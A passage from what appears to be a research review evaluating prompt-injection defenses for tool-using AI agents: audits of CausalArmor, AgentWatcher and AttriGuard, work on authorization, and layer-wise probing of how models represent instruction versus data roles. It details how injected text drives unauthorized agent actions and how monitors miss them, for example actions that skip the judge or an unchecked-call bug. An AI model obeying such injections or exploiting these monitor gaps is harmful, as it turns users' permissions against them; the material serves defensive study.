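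| Scoring model and threshold | Authorized actions flagged | Unauthorized actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, zero | 30 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| Llama, no false alarms | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Gemma, zero | 35 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Gemma, no false alarms | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

No threshold cleanly separated authorized and unauthorized actions with either Llama or Gemma. At CausalArmor's default threshold of zero, both models flagged most unauthorized actions but also most authorized ones. Avoiding every false alarm meant missing 75% of the unauthorized actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma.

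These figures come from a reconstruction of CausalArmor's signal. Ahad and colleagues couldn't obtain the code, so they rebuilt the leave-one-out score, the length normalization and the zero threshold from the published description. They then checked that the rebuilt defense behaved roughly as reported, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. In their main check, 3.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 51.5% of ordinary tasks. For that agent, *CausalArmor* reports an attack success rate of at most 0.62% and a task completion rate of 56.3%, so the reconstruction may be somewhat weaker than the original.

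A false alarm also does less harm than the table might suggest, because CausalArmor responds by rewriting the tool result. The rewritten version should still contain Alice's account number, so the agent can make the payment. In a separate check, the reconstruction raised an alarm on 18 of 26 harmless decisions, and each rewrite took about 2.4 seconds. Ahad and colleagues don't claim that these alarms caused any task to fail. The audit is therefore a much stronger objection to using the score as a verdict than to using it to decide when to rewrite.

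### Two other paths from influence to a decision

AgentWatcher has a language model apply written rules to the most influential outside text. When that text agreed with the user, it did fairly well on the matched cases, flagging 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and 4 of 24 authorized ones. When the text conflicted with the user, AgentWatcher flagged all 24 unauthorized actions and all 24 authorized ones. In a separate test on 200 tasks, it lowered the attack success rate from 16% to 0% but lowered the share of completed tasks from 60% to 28%.

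Ahad and colleagues then tested AttriGuard on the matched cases, with 240 trials for each kind of action:

| Outcome | Authorized actions | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically as an exact match | 70 (29.2%) | 138 (57.5%) |
| Went to the judge | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judge | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorized actions it received and 66% of the authorized ones. But it received only actions that didn't exactly match what the agent proposed after reading the rewritten text. More than half of the unauthorized actions did match, so they never reached the judge. Ahad and colleagues couldn't establish that the conflicting instruction caused these matches.

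AttriGuard may not really block authorized actions more often than unauthorized ones. The trials repeat only 24 cases, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from blocking unauthorized actions 36 percentage points less often to blocking them 15 points more often. The table does show why an auditor should count the actions that skip a check as well as measure the check's accuracy.

### Running AttriGuard to the end of the task

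A blocked agent can try something else, so Ahad and colleagues also ran complete tasks. They tested 14 benchmark tasks in three settings: no added text, added text that agreed with the user, and added text that conflicted with the user. In each setting, they ran every task five times with AttriGuard on and five times with it off, for a total of 420 runs, 70 in each combination.

| Added text | Unauthorized outcome, off → on | Authorized outcome, off → on |
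|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 58.6% → 50.0% |
| Agrees with the user | 0% → 0% | 85.7% → 74.3% |
| Conflicts with the user | 24.3% → 2.9% | 54.3% → 67.1% |

AttriGuard did much better here than in the gate trials. When the injected text conflicted with the user's request, unauthorized outcomes fell from 17 runs to 2. Ahad and colleagues predicted that the defense would reduce authorized outcomes more when the text conflicted with the request than when it agreed, but the opposite happened. The rise in authorized outcomes from 54.3% to 67.1% could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the change includes zero.

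In the runs with conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorized actions, and in 12 of those cases the agent then did what the user wanted. It also blocked nine authorized actions, and the user did not get the intended outcome in any of those cases.

The tested version of AttriGuard had a bug that let some actions run without the usual check after an earlier intervention. This happened to 18 of the 168 privileged calls, and two of the 18 carried out the unauthorized action. Only two defended runs ended in an unauthorized outcome, so the bug apparently accounts for both. A small patch restored the check.

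An audit like this would need to score more than the tool's name and whether the task succeeded. In another experiment, Ahad and colleagues froze runs just before a privileged action, had a model choose that action again and replayed the remaining steps. In 23 of 78 combinations of model and decision, the task still counted as a success although the new action had a different effect. In 22 of those 23, the model had called the intended tool, so a score based on tool names would have missed the change.

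### Influence and permission

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, point out an even simpler problem with comparing the user's influence with that of a tool result. If a user asks an agent to add a software package and the agent picks it from a catalogue, the request contains no package name, so the catalogue has more influence than the request every time, even when every entry is honest. They cite the matched audit as direct evidence that influence can't show whether an action was authorized.

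AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, partly addresses this by distinguishing outside text that supplies information from outside text that directs the agent. Suppose a user asks the agent to write to Alice if a web page is in English and to Bob if it isn't. The page's language legitimately determines whether the agent writes to Alice or Bob, but an email to Carol would require the page to direct the agent, which AttriGuard is designed to detect. This seems a better test for an attack than comparing total influence, but it still doesn't establish whether the user gave permission, as the to-do list example shows.

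An agent can also take an unauthorized action without any outside influence. If the user asks it to pay $100 and it mistakenly enters $1,000, attribution may well point to the user's request, but the user didn't authorize that amount. Finding the error requires comparing the payment with the request.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats injection as a way for an outsider to use the agent's permissions. It argues that filtering malicious text without limiting those permissions treats only the symptom, and that limiting them addresses only part of the cause unless the system also tracks untrusted influence. For the payment to Alice, limiting permissions would mean checking that the user asked to pay her and that the account is hers.

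### When a message's role affects the choice of tool

All these safeguards observe the agent from outside. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, October 2026) examines where open models internally represent a message's role, meaning whether it is an instruction to follow or data to process. "Before" in the title means at an earlier layer of the network, since text passes through the layers in order. The paper's main model, Qwen2.5-7B, has 28 layers.

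The researchers wrote pairs of prompts in which the same words had different roles. For example, "Calculate 24 plus 76" might follow a request to carry it out or a request to summarize it as a note. They varied the content, phrasing and use of quotation marks to produce 1,440 prompts. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, to tell the roles apart. In the strictest test, they reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training. Given one instruction and one piece of data, the probe ranked them correctly 92% of the time for both Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, was correct 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

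The probe may be detecting something besides role. A model about to calculate a sum is probably in a different state from one about to write a summary, and the probe could be using that difference.

To test whether the role information affects behavior, Yu and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts in which one needed a weather tool and the other a calculator. They ran the model on one prompt and copied part of its internal state from the other. Let *h* be the state being edited, *h*<sub>D</sub> the state from the other prompt and *d* the role direction, which is the difference between the average states for instructions and for data, scaled to length 1. The edited state is

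*h*′ = *h* + [(*h*<sub>D</sub> − *h*) · *d*] *d*

This replaces only the component along *d*. If *h* = (1, 3), *h*<sub>D</sub> = (5, 4) and *d* = (1, 0), the edited state is (5, 3). In a comparison run, they kept the role component and copied everything else. The table shows how often each edit made Qwen switch tools:

| Layer | Copying the role component | Copying everything else | Copying the whole state |
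|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 82% | 4% | 100% |
| 20 | 96% | 6% | 100% |
| 22 | 98% | 7% | 100% |

A probe could identify the role in earlier layers, where changing it did not affect which tool the model chose. In an easier test with new templates, a probe was perfectly accurate by layer 4. The effect on tool choice appeared suddenly between layers 16 and 18.

The result is hard to interpret because both prompts in each pair contain a genuine user instruction. They differ in the tool required but not in the role of the text. If copying the "role" component changes which tool the model calls, that component must also carry information about the tool by layer 18. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tests sensitivity to this direction and doesn't compare prompts that differ only in role.

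Their tests on real agent tasks support that caution. On 240 AgentDojo runs with Qwen, weakening the role direction at layer 20 left attack success nearly unchanged, at 33.8% compared with 34.6% originally. Using a direction based on the difference between runs in which the agent obeyed an injection and runs in which it resisted lowered attack success to 21.2%. On a separate set of 96 runs, attack success fell from 84.4% to 31.3% when they edited the last token before the action and to 28.1% when they edited the injected text, but it barely changed when they edited a random token.

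*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) also found that edits had the most effect in late layers, but the effect was much smaller. For 90 injections that a model had obeyed, the study replaced the model's internal state with the average state from injections it had resisted. Even at the best layer, this changed the outcome in only 12.2% of cases, while using average states from another set of prompts changed it in 18.9%.

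The directions Yu and colleagues found also worked poorly outside the setting they came from. A direction learned from artificial tool outputs lowered the success rate of attacks in those outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had little effect on injections in workplace chat or the agent's stored memory. A direction learned from memory lowered the success rate of memory attacks from 62.4% to 18.5%. The probe could still detect the role after Yu and colleagues removed information about which of these sources the text came from, so a defender could detect the role accurately without knowing which edit would change the agent's behavior.
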